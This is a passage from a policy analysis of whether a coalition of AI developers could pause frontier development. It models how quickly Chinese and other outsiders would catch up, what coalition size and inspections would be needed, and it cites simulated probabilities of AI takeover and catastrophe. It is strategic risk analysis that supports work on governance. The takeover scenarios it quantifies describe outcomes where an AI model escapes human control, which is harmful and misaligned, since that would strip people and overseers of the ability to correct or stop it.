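| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 |

Under the square-root rule, 11 percent of the leader's compute supports research at 33 percent of the leader's speed, and 29 percent supports research at 53 percent. Interpolating between the table's rows gives catch-up times of roughly eight and a half months at the slower speed and seven months at the faster one. Chip counts alone therefore suggest that China would catch up sooner than the AI Futures Project expects.

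They probably somewhat overstate China's speed, though, because American companies have more capable AI doing their research. Allowing for that puts China's unaided speed at a quarter to a half of the leaders' recent pace. With a six-month lag, the constant-speed formula then gives 8.3 to 11.1 months. The year is slightly above that range, but close enough that present evidence can't rule it out.

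### If diffusion doesn't fade in proportion to the gap

The formula gives long catch-up times because it assumes that help from the leader shrinks in proportion to the gap. If help stayed constant until the follower caught up, the follower would keep its full speed of 1 and close the gap in exactly six months, whatever share of its progress came from diffusion. The next table applies several other assumptions to the same follower, which starts six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. These figures are again new calculations and don't come from Gan.

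| How help changes as the gap closes | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| It stays constant until the follower draws level | 6.0 |
| It depends on the gap three months earlier | 7.1 |
| It falls with the square root of the gap | 9.0 |
| It falls in proportion to the gap, as Gan assumes | 12.1 |
| It stays constant until the follower is two months behind, then stops | 14.0 |
| It falls with the square of the gap | 16.6 |

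This assumption matters as much as the size of the lag. Depending on the assumption, the catch-up time ranges from six to 17 months. Under Gan's assumption, it ranges from eight to 16 months for lags of four to eight months.

Which row applies depends on how outsiders learn from the leader. The gains from imitating a leader's answers run out steadily, much as Gan assumes, while leaked or published methods would keep helping for longer.

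The second row allows for the time a developer needs to use what it has learned. A training run lasts about three months, so a model released today reflects help that its developer collected when it was further behind. The row is probably too pessimistic for the coalition, because some of the older help would duplicate what the follower has since worked out by itself. But it shows that a short delay in absorbing help could remove most of the extra time from Gan's assumption.

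Unreleased models have the opposite effect. The fifth row roughly describes outsiders chasing a coalition that has withheld its latest two months of progress. A coalition can put itself in that position by not releasing its newest models, though it has no control over how quickly rivals learn from what they already have.

Gan's assumption is a sensible middle case, but nobody has tested it. A government that needed to be confident of staying ahead would have to plan for a shorter catch-up time.

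### Why more chips mean less time

The simple formula keeps the follower's own research at a constant speed, but outsiders will install more chips during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The formula needs only a small change to include this. If own research grows at a rate g each month, the catch-up time becomes

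T = ln(1 + (d + g)G₀/a) / (d + g)

Doubling every year means g = 0.058. The follower with a six-month lag and an 80 percent diffusion share then catches up in 10 months, about two months sooner than before.

Gan's fuller version includes the same growth and still gives 12 months, partly because he fitted it to do so. The fit works because his follower starts at the speed the leader had six months before the halt, when AI helped less with research and there were fewer chips. By his fitted values, that is about 62 percent of the leader's speed on the day of the halt.

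Compute growth matters even more when an outsider joins a pause and later leaves it. While both sides comply, neither model improves and the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's calculation, a follower that leaves on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. It would need 10.3 months if it left after six months, 8.6 after a year, 7.1 after 18 months and 5.7 after two years. Waiting a year doubles the speed of the follower's own research but shortens the catch-up time by only 28 percent, because the help it gets from the leader's frozen models does not increase.

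These shorter times apply to a coalition whose least committed member might leave, and to an agreement that one side breaks in secret. They don't apply to an outsider that never joined, because it starts catching up on the first day of the pause, and the 12 months already include the chips it would add along the way.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would be much quicker. Gan finds that it would close a six-month lag in 4.4 months without any diffusion. It takes less than six months because it has the leader's present compute, while the leader made the same progress with the smaller amount it had then. With half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier, the follower takes exactly six months. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it takes eight months by Gan's formula.

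Few outsiders have that much compute, but a Chinese national project might come close. Parrack's figures allow for a project that pools enough chips to have a little over half the compute of the leading American company. Gan's formula gives such a project a catch-up time of just under six months, even if it learned nothing more from the United States. A long pause would give China both a reason and the time to pool its chips.

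### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader slows to a speed s instead of halting, the gap changes each month by s − a − dG. The leader adds s to it, and the follower's own research and diffusion take the rest away. The gap settles where these cancel out:

G = (s − a) / d

If s is smaller than a, that level is negative and the outsider eventually overtakes the leader. To avoid this, the leader has to move at least as fast as the outsider's own research. The outsider's total speed before the slowdown doesn't affect this minimum, because much of that speed disappears as the gap closes.

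The next table uses the same six-month lag and the simple formula. The last column shows how much time a complete halt would provide if the leader first spent a year at reduced speed.

| Leader's speed, compared with before | Overtaken after, if own research is 20% of the leader's former speed | Overtaken after, if it is 50% | Catch-up time left after a year, in the 20% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a halt) | 12 months | 8 months | Almost none |
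| 10% | 16 months | 10 months | 2.6 months |
| 20% | Never | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| 30% | Never | 15 months | 5.9 months |
| 50% | Never | Never | 8.2 months |

A leader might believe the 20 percent figure and therefore slow to 30 percent of its former speed, expecting to keep its lead permanently. If the outsider's own research were actually running at 50 percent, the leader would lose its lead after 15 months.

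The last column shows a drawback of slowing down early. At half speed the leader is never overtaken, but after a year at that speed, a later halt could gain it only about eight months instead of 12. A coalition that expects the most dangerous stage of development to come later may therefore want to slow down only a little until then.

Gan converts the minimum speed into a share of compute. Before the slowdown, the leader in his simulation uses half its compute to make models more capable. Because research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, moving at 13 percent of full speed takes 0.13² of that half, or 0.86 percent of the leader's total compute. In the simulation, a leader that uses 0.5 percent of its compute for this work loses its lead after about 20 months.

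That floor rises with the square of the outsider's speed. The leader needs about 3 percent of its compute if the outsider's own research runs at a quarter of the leader's full speed, and 12.5 percent if it runs at half.

The AI Futures Project's proposed limits fall between those two figures. Starting from Gan's 50 percent, leaders held to 5 percent would move at roughly 32 percent of their former speed, or 45 percent if published safety research added as much progress as the group assumes. At either speed, they would stay ahead of an outsider whose own research runs at a quarter of the leaders' former speed. An outsider running at half the leaders' former speed would pass them after 16 to 28 months. A regulator could raise the limit before then if it noticed in time how fast the outsider was moving.

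Leaders can also pause and later restart, which the AI Futures Project recommends if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. With a six-month lag and an 80 percent diffusion share, a six-month halt reduces the lead to 1.9 months. If the leader then returns to full speed, the lead grows back to five months after about 11 more months, because a follower that close has little to learn from the leader. Recovery takes longer against a more self-sufficient follower, about a year and a half if diffusion supplies only half the follower's progress. The coalition would also have to restart before being overtaken, since the formula doesn't model what a follower might do with the lead.

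### An estimate for late 2026

The next table applies the formula to China's lag in December 2026 (about 7.5 months, counting unreleased models). It uses the same two limits for the speed of China's own research.

| Assumptions | Own research at half the leaders' speed | Own research at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant research speed, follower keeping pace before the halt | 10.4 months | 13.9 months |
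| The same, but own research doubles in speed every year | 8.5 months | 11.1 months |
| Own research doubles every year, and the follower was moving at 60% of the leaders' pace | 10.2 months | 13.6 months |

The third row is there because Chinese developers may not be keeping pace with American ones. The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 27 points a year between April and November. In July, scaling01 estimated that the two fastest Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, were gaining 16.2 and 13.8 points a year. If Z.ai's trend still held in the autumn, the company was improving at 60 percent of the American pace. Chinese developers have probably sped up since July as their own AI tools improved, so the true figure may well be higher.

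The table gives a range of about eight to 14 months for a halt by all American developers. A year falls in the upper half of that range. Each additional month of lag adds 1.4 to 1.8 months to the catch-up times in the first row, so a two-month error in measuring the lag would change them by about as much as switching columns.

Some possibilities fall outside the range. If diffusion didn't fade at all and the follower had been keeping pace, the catch-up time would equal the lag, 7.5 months. Theft of the best model's parameters could end the lead in days. Strict limits on access imposed well before the halt could extend the catch-up time past 14 months, as could chip controls that stopped Chinese research from doubling in speed each year. Gan points out that a government that saw its rival halt might also increase its investment and build data centers faster.

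### What to watch once a pause has begun

A coalition could improve its estimate during the pause by comparing outsiders' progress with a fixed target. On the first day, it would record how its best models, including unreleased ones, score on a set of private tests, then run the same tests on every new outside model. scaling01's forecast also used a fixed target. It held Mythos Preview's estimated score at 161 and calculated when Chinese trend lines would reach it, which gave December 23, 2026 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai. Dated forecasts are easy to check, and a miss of several months would be a reason to revise the assumed speeds of progress.

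Unfortunately, estimating the diffusion share from test scores would be slow. With a six-month lag and constant speeds, the formula predicts that the gap, measured in months of the leader's former progress, would shrink as follows.

| Diffusion share | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | Follower ahead |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.3 | Follower ahead |
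| 80% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

After three months the rows are almost identical, even though the catch-up times range from six to 15 months. The largest difference is 0.6 months of progress, or a little over one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the pace of late 2026. Two models' scores have to differ by about three points before anyone can be confident the difference is real. After six months, scores still couldn't distinguish a follower that needs eight months to catch up from one that needs 12.

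Other observations bear more directly on the quantities in the formula. If an outside model solves problems that no model the coalition sells can solve, that ability must come from something other than imitation, so a should go up. Satellite images, customs records and chip prices would show whether outsiders' compute was growing as fast as the calculation assumes. If the coalition closed its services to outsiders and their progress barely slowed over the next two training runs, that would mean d was smaller than expected. A confirmed theft of methods or parameters would reduce G immediately, and the coalition would have to recalculate from the new gap.

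The calculation should also assume that outsiders have better models than they have announced. DeepMind, for example, had Gopher for a year before announcing it. The gap measured when an outsider releases a model is the gap on the day it finished training that model, perhaps one to several months earlier.

The coalition also needs time to restart. If its next model takes three months to train, the frontier does not advance until three months after the decision to resume. The coalition has to decide by the ninth month if outsiders would catch up in 12 months, and by the fifth if they would catch up in eight. In the fifth month, though, the formula gives a difference of less than half a month of progress between the slower and faster outsiders, which no available test could detect. A cautious coalition would therefore schedule its restart for the earlier date and postpone it only if evidence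 about outsiders' chips and methods suggested a slower catch-up.

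## How large a coalition makes a pause worthwhile

If every American developer halted today, a Chinese developer would probably reach the frontier in eight to 14 months. The halt is worthwhile only if the safety gains made in those months outweigh the harm from the outsider catching up. Adding members to the coalition can lengthen this period, but by how much depends more on which developers stay out than on how many join.

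### A test of worth

A pause gives the coalition at most as much time as the strongest outsider needs to catch up. It is worthwhile if the risk the coalition removes in that time exceeds the added risk and loss from outsiders catching up. A pause also delays the benefits of AI. For example, Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so a one-year pause might delay those cures by up to a year.

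A rough version of the test needs four quantities:

- R is the chance of catastrophe if everyone races.
- P is the chance of catastrophe if the coalition halts and keeps its lead.
- q is the chance that the halt costs the coalition its lead for good.
- X is the chance of an outcome as bad as catastrophe once the lead has gone.

Leaving delayed benefits aside, halting is better than racing if

(1 − q)P + qX < R

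The case for a pause is weakest when X is 100 percent, meaning that losing the lead is as bad as losing control of AI. The halt then passes the test if q is below (R − P) / (1 − P).

| Whose risk figures | R | P | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, for a 12-month halt by the leader | 80% | 29% | 72% |
| AI Futures Project, for domestic regulation | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| An imaginary skeptic | 5% | 3% | 2% |

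Someone who accepts either of the first two rows should support the halt even if the United States would more likely than not lose its lead as a result. The skeptic should oppose the halt if there is even a one in 40 chance of losing the lead. So people who argue about China may really be disagreeing about how dangerous racing is.

The first two rows are scenario assumptions, and they aren't independent. The AI Futures Project chose its figures "for the sake of example." It assumes a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and that rules limiting each company's risk could cut this to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan fitted his simulation to both numbers and added a follower whose development is also dangerous, which raises the full-speed risk to 80 percent.

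There is little evidence about X either. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and why a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If X were 50 percent, the halt in the first two rows would pass the test at any value of q, but the skeptic's limit would rise only to 4 percent.

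### Why counting members misleads

A partial pause gains only as much time as the fastest outsider needs to catch up, so a new member adds much time only if it was the fastest outsider before it joined. Suppose Anthropic pauses while OpenAI and Google, which are at most two months behind, continue. If OpenAI joins, Google could still catch up within two months. If Google joins too, the next American company to catch up might be Meta, which would need two to six months if it is as far behind as it was in April. Once every American company has joined, the fastest outsider would need eight months or more. Adding Moonshot would then gain little more time, because several other Chinese developers are close behind it.

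A coalition's share of compute is just as misleading a guide to how much time a pause would gain. Parrack estimates that the United States has 90 percent of the combined American and Chinese AI compute. If the leading American company has a fifth of the American total, a coalition of everyone else in both countries would have 82 percent of the compute but gain two months at most. A coalition of all the American companies, without China, would have 90 percent and gain eight to 14 months.

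A strong company that stays out of the pause also gives other developers better models to learn from. If Google kept releasing better models, Chinese developers wouldn't slow down as they approached the level where the coalition had paused. They would reach that level in about seven and a half months, which is their current lag, and Google would be far beyond it by then.

A larger coalition is more likely to lose a member. If each of five members independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving within a year, the chance that at least one leaves is 41 percent. A departure hardly matters if the member was far behind, but any of the leading American companies could end the pause by leaving.

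| Coalition | Strongest outsider | Time before it catches up | What outsiders stop receiving | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading US developer | Another leading US developer | 0 to 2 months | New models from one company | Competitors carry on |
| All US developers | A Chinese developer | About 8 to 14 months | New American models and methods | Theft of a model, or a US company that escapes the rules |
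| The US and its allies, including chip suppliers | A Chinese developer | About 10 to 18 months | The same, plus many chips and rented data centers | Smuggling, or an ally that resumes sales |
| The US and China | A small developer elsewhere, or a secret project | Perhaps 2 to 5 years | New models from nearly every strong developer | Secret development by either country |

### One developer stops

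In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued against pausing alone. Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*) but would not create the public deliberation it thinks is missing. It also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

The short lags among American companies support this. Milder measures by one company gain even less time. Anthropic has committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that keeping up this wait throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks. He estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while other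 research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that Anthropic's argument leaves out many of the effects a lone halt could have. A company that gave up its most profitable products would show that it believed its own warnings, and governments might then act, though nobody can quantify this effect. OpenAI's competitors carried on through its two halts in 2026, but those lasted only weeks, and OpenAI always meant to resume. One company's halt is clearly not worthwhile as a way of holding back the frontier, but it might be worthwhile as a way of persuading others to join, if the company could withstand falling behind.

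### All American developers stop

The companies could agree among themselves to halt, or Congress could require them to. Felstead explains that an agreement would be legally risky because a joint promise to stop developing products looks much like an agreement to limit output. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons.

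Felstead applies the law to a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a danger test and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the companies face little legal risk because they have made no agreement. If they sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

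A safety defense might not help. The Supreme Court rejected one from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and Felstead doubts that judges would readily accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry. Companies that lost an antitrust suit could owe triple damages. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove this risk, because companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring. It would also bind every American developer on the same day, so the coalition would skip the stages when one missing company would spoil it.

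*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies that care only about profit could keep to a slower pace without a law. Each company chooses a speed between zero and one for improving its AI model, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible when the better of the two models is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own model improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves.

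If both race, profits grow at α − β, but there is a yearly risk of disaster, λ. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), without the risk. With a discount rate r and a constant λ, the value of racing relative to current profits is 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ), and the value of pacing is 1 / (r − g(α − β)). Pacing is therefore worth more to both if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If racing raises profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, both companies would be better off pacing when racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 10 percent a year. The threshold is that high because the companies count only their own lost profits.

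Even if a coalition is large enough to make a pause worthwhile, each company in it might gain by racing while the others hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is stable. At intermediate risk either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. At high risk only pacing is stable. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Secret models make it harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices.

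In the model, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, even when both companies would then pause. That is discouraging for anyone hoping China will join a pause while it is behind. But it also means that an outsider catching up need not start a new race, if the outsider fears disaster too.

The safety benefit of a halt depends heavily on how the coalition uses the time. Gan simulates the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the simulation, the follower races throughout.

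| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger everywhere | Chance if each country's danger lasts until its own arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and sells all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Doesn't slow down, but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute | 57% | 99% |
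| Slows to 5% of compute for stronger models, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, safety research alone does more good than a halt alone. With Gan's parameters, a one-year halt makes every later stage about 89 percent less dangerous if research compute moves to safety, but only about 40 percent less dangerous if all compute goes to customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure, which would give all compute to customers, is therefore a poor use of the lead unless something better soon replaces it. The group says a minimum allocation for safety research would be desirable but harder to enforce during a halt.

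The last two rows show that a rule that works for a country with no rival can backfire when another country is racing. Without a follower, using only older models would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the ceiling would lower it to 65 percent. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two countries have very dangerous models at once. Amodei's November proposal includes a version of the older-model rule, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a stronger model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and he wants a longer one. Gan's result is a reason to test any longer wait against a racing follower before adopting it.

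### What America's allies add

Chinese developers remain the strongest outsiders whether or not America's allies join, so pausing the allies' own AI development adds little. The allies contribute mainly by slowing China down. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier developer, but its membership matters far more than its share of compute suggests because the Dutch company ASML supplies chipmaking machines that nobody can replace.

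The next table shows how much time the allies could add if their controls worked very well. It applies two formulas, one with constant speed and one with growing research capacity, to China's current lag of 7.5 months.

| What happens to Chinese developers | Months to catch up, if their own research runs at half the leaders' speed | If it runs at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research capacity doubles every year | 8.5 | 11.1 |
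| Research capacity stops growing | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| Research capacity stops growing, and diffusion halves | 12.2 | 18.3 |

Chips already in China would keep working, and Chinese factories would make a few more, so it is optimistic to assume that growth would stop completely. Chip controls also take effect slowly, so the allies would be more useful in a slowdown of several years than in a one-year halt.

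Gan uses a simulation to estimate how much the extra time reduces the chance of catastrophe. Halving diffusion and using all of the longer halt lowers it from 29 percent to 18 percent. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, or halving the growth of its research capacity, lowers it from 29 percent to 24 percent. These figures all assume that the first arrival ends the danger.

IFP recommends that the United States and its allies tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together. It also says that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A coalition might disadvantage some of its own members, since an ally whose companies lose Chinese customers loses more money than one with nothing to sell. Such an ally would have a good reason to resume sales if the United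 States didn't compensate it.

### The United States and China stop together

Once China joins, the strongest outsider has far less compute than the leading company, but it can start from a downloaded Chinese open-weight model about 7.5 months behind the frontier, counting unreleased models. If it has 1 percent of the leader's research compute and doubles that every six months, it would catch up in 26 months, according to Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion. If the coalition kept it from buying more chips, it would need about five years. With 10 percent of the leader's compute and the same growth, it would need only 13 months, so the coalition would have to prevent large data centers from moving to countries outside it.

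In Gan's simulation, China's participation makes little difference if the pause lasts only a year. A 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But China's participation lets the leader pause for longer than a year. The risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. If getting from automated programming to superhuman science takes 36 months instead of 18, the risks for those two longer pauses are 26 and 10 percent.

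These low figures depend on Gan's large assumption that the first country to reach AI that surpasses all human scientists can also end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps through some defensive intervention. If it can't, the follower keeps developing AI after the leader has safely reached that level, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent.

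The two figures imply a 77 percent chance of catastrophe in the follower's remaining development. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, so two years of waiting make each later stage of its development only 64 percent less dangerous. A pause that ends with both countries free to race would therefore postpone much of the danger from the less careful country.

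The follower's safety research matters in an American halt for the same reason. In the version where the danger continues, a 12-month halt by the leader leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47 percent if the follower instead keeps its usual rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A coalition should therefore share its safety findings with outsiders wherever this wouldn't also make their models stronger.

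### How long the two could trust each other

An agreement that includes China would remove the problem of China catching up as an outsider, but each government would be tempted to cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. In Gan's model, a government does best by secretly advancing while the other pauses. It then gets a payoff of 3.2 and the other gets 0.6, compared with 2.5 each if both pause and 1.0 each if both race.

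1. Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.
2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of this reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 percent.
3. Inspectors have only until the cheat catches up. If they would uncover cheating at a rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, mw has to be at least 0.383.
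4. Each government gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for inspections. Gan sets the price at 27m, which limits m to 0.056.
5. The time available must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 6.9 months after 18.9 months, because both countries keep adding chips. From then on, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

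| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
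| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |

Gan says he had no evidence to guide some of his payoffs, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The direction of each change is more believable than the dates. The last two rows are worrying because China's own research probably runs at a quarter to a half of the leaders' pace, which is closer to those cases than to Gan's main one. Cheaper inspections would help a good deal. At half the price, the countries would need only 3.45 months of warning, and the follower in the 61 percent row would still take 3.55 months to catch up after two years.

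With Gan's minimum number of inspections, which is barely enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of catching up before inspectors found out. A government that wanted to prevent a breakout, and not only make one unprofitable, would need more inspections.

A threat to restart also has to be believable, and greater danger can make an agreement harder to start because it weakens that threat. When Gan replaces the example's milder risks with those from his own simulation, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable.

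Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his main simulation, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The AI Futures Project lists other drawbacks of bringing China in. Two governments would take longer to agree on inspectors than one would. Without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily. A long agreement would also leave a large stock of compute that neither country was using to improve its models. If the agreement collapsed, both could put that compute into a very fast race. The group's plan for an international deal therefore includes a threat of mutual destruction of compute, which would be less necessary under domestic rules.

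### How much time is enough

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making models safe, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, a coalition of democracies may be large enough. He wants to slow development without halting it, and a slowdown can delay dangerous capabilities for longer than the catch-up time. At half speed, Gan's 18-month period would take 36 months. By the simple formula, the United States would stay ahead throughout if China's own research ran at no more than half the former American speed. Half is the top of the likely range, and growth in Chinese compute would make staying ahead harder, so two years is possible but far from certain.

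Lifland disagrees about how much work remains. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so China would very likely have to join the slowdown. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's conditions for a pause. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he puts less weight on them and would keep export controls. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

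Slowing American models would probably slow Chinese progress too. *America First* suggests it might slow everyone, in which case nobody else may need to join. But America could do without partners only if Chinese developers got nearly all their progress from American developers, and the evidence doesn't support that.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win at AI, which are supplying the open-weight models that everyone builds on and reaching superintelligence first. He says China already leads in open models, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. His complaint about open models concerns the tests and controls that Amodei wants before release. A halt on training alone would still let American companies release weaker open models. His complaint about superintelligence is correct if the pause outlasts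 the coalition's lead over China, so a coalition without China needs a date for restarting.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten argued similarly in 2025 that protecting the compute advantage and American secrets matters more to the race than safety rules do. This argument works well for the rules Astral Codex Ten discussed, such as requiring companies to publish how their models should behave, but it is much weaker for a year-long halt, which could use up the whole lead.

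Lifland would accept that cost at first. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate very hard. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The longer the talks last, the more of its lead the United States would lose by halting. If China is 7.5 months behind, the simple formula implies that a three-month halt would close about a third of the capability gap, and a six-month halt 60 to 65 percent of it. China could also gain by drawing out the talks. The United States would have a better chance of success if inspectors and their tools were ready before the halt began. IFP proposes starting now, using a fully verifiable data center to test the tools and working with China on how to verify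 an agreement.
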